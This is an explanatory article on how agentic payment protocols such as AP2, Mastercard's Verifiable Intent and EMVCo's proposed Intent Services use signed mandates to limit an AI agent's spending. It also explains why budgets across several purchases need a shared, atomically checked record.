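AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* controls consumer payments with mandates, which are signed authorizations for what an agent may buy and how it may pay. An open mandate sets conditions before the agent has chosen a purchase, and a closed one authorizes a specific purchase. A user can put conditions such as a budget or a list of allowed payment instruments in an open payment mandate, but including a budget does not create a running total of what the agent spends.

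According to Eco, a payments vendor, the agent signs each closed mandate itself, and verifiers check it against every constraint in the open mandate. This is enough to enforce a limit on one purchase. To enforce a budget across several purchases, the verifier also needs to know what the agent has already spent under the same open mandate, including at other shops.

Verifiable Intent is a related open-source specification from Mastercard. Mastercard developed it with Google and aligned it with AP2, Fintech News Singapore reports. AgentLair (2026), a vendor's blog, gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend $200 a month at grocery stores. According to the project's own description, mirrored by ecosyste.ms, the payment network receives the final payment details and the merchant receives the checkout details, so each sees only what it needs.

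This division protects privacy and also determines who could keep a total. A merchant knows only its own sales. The network processes every payment made over it, so it is better placed to keep a total. But Mastercard wants the specification to work on other payment networks too. If a user's agent has cards on two networks that count separately, a $200 monthly limit would let it spend $200 on each. In AP2, the payment mandate also goes to the credential provider, the service that holds the user's payment methods. That provider could count across several cards, as long as the agent pays only through it.

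EMVCo, the body that maintains technical standards for card payments, has proposed a shared record for this purpose. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes an agent that makes several $70 purchases. The first three may be within the user's monthly limit, but the fourth may exceed it even though the credential is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. EMVCo's draft would add "Intent Services", through which authorized companies could register, look up and manage what the user has allowed, including cumulative limits.

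Such a service could act as a state authority for card payments if it checks the limit and reserves the amount in one step. If companies could only look up the balance, two merchants could still check it at the same time and both approve payments that together exceed the limit.
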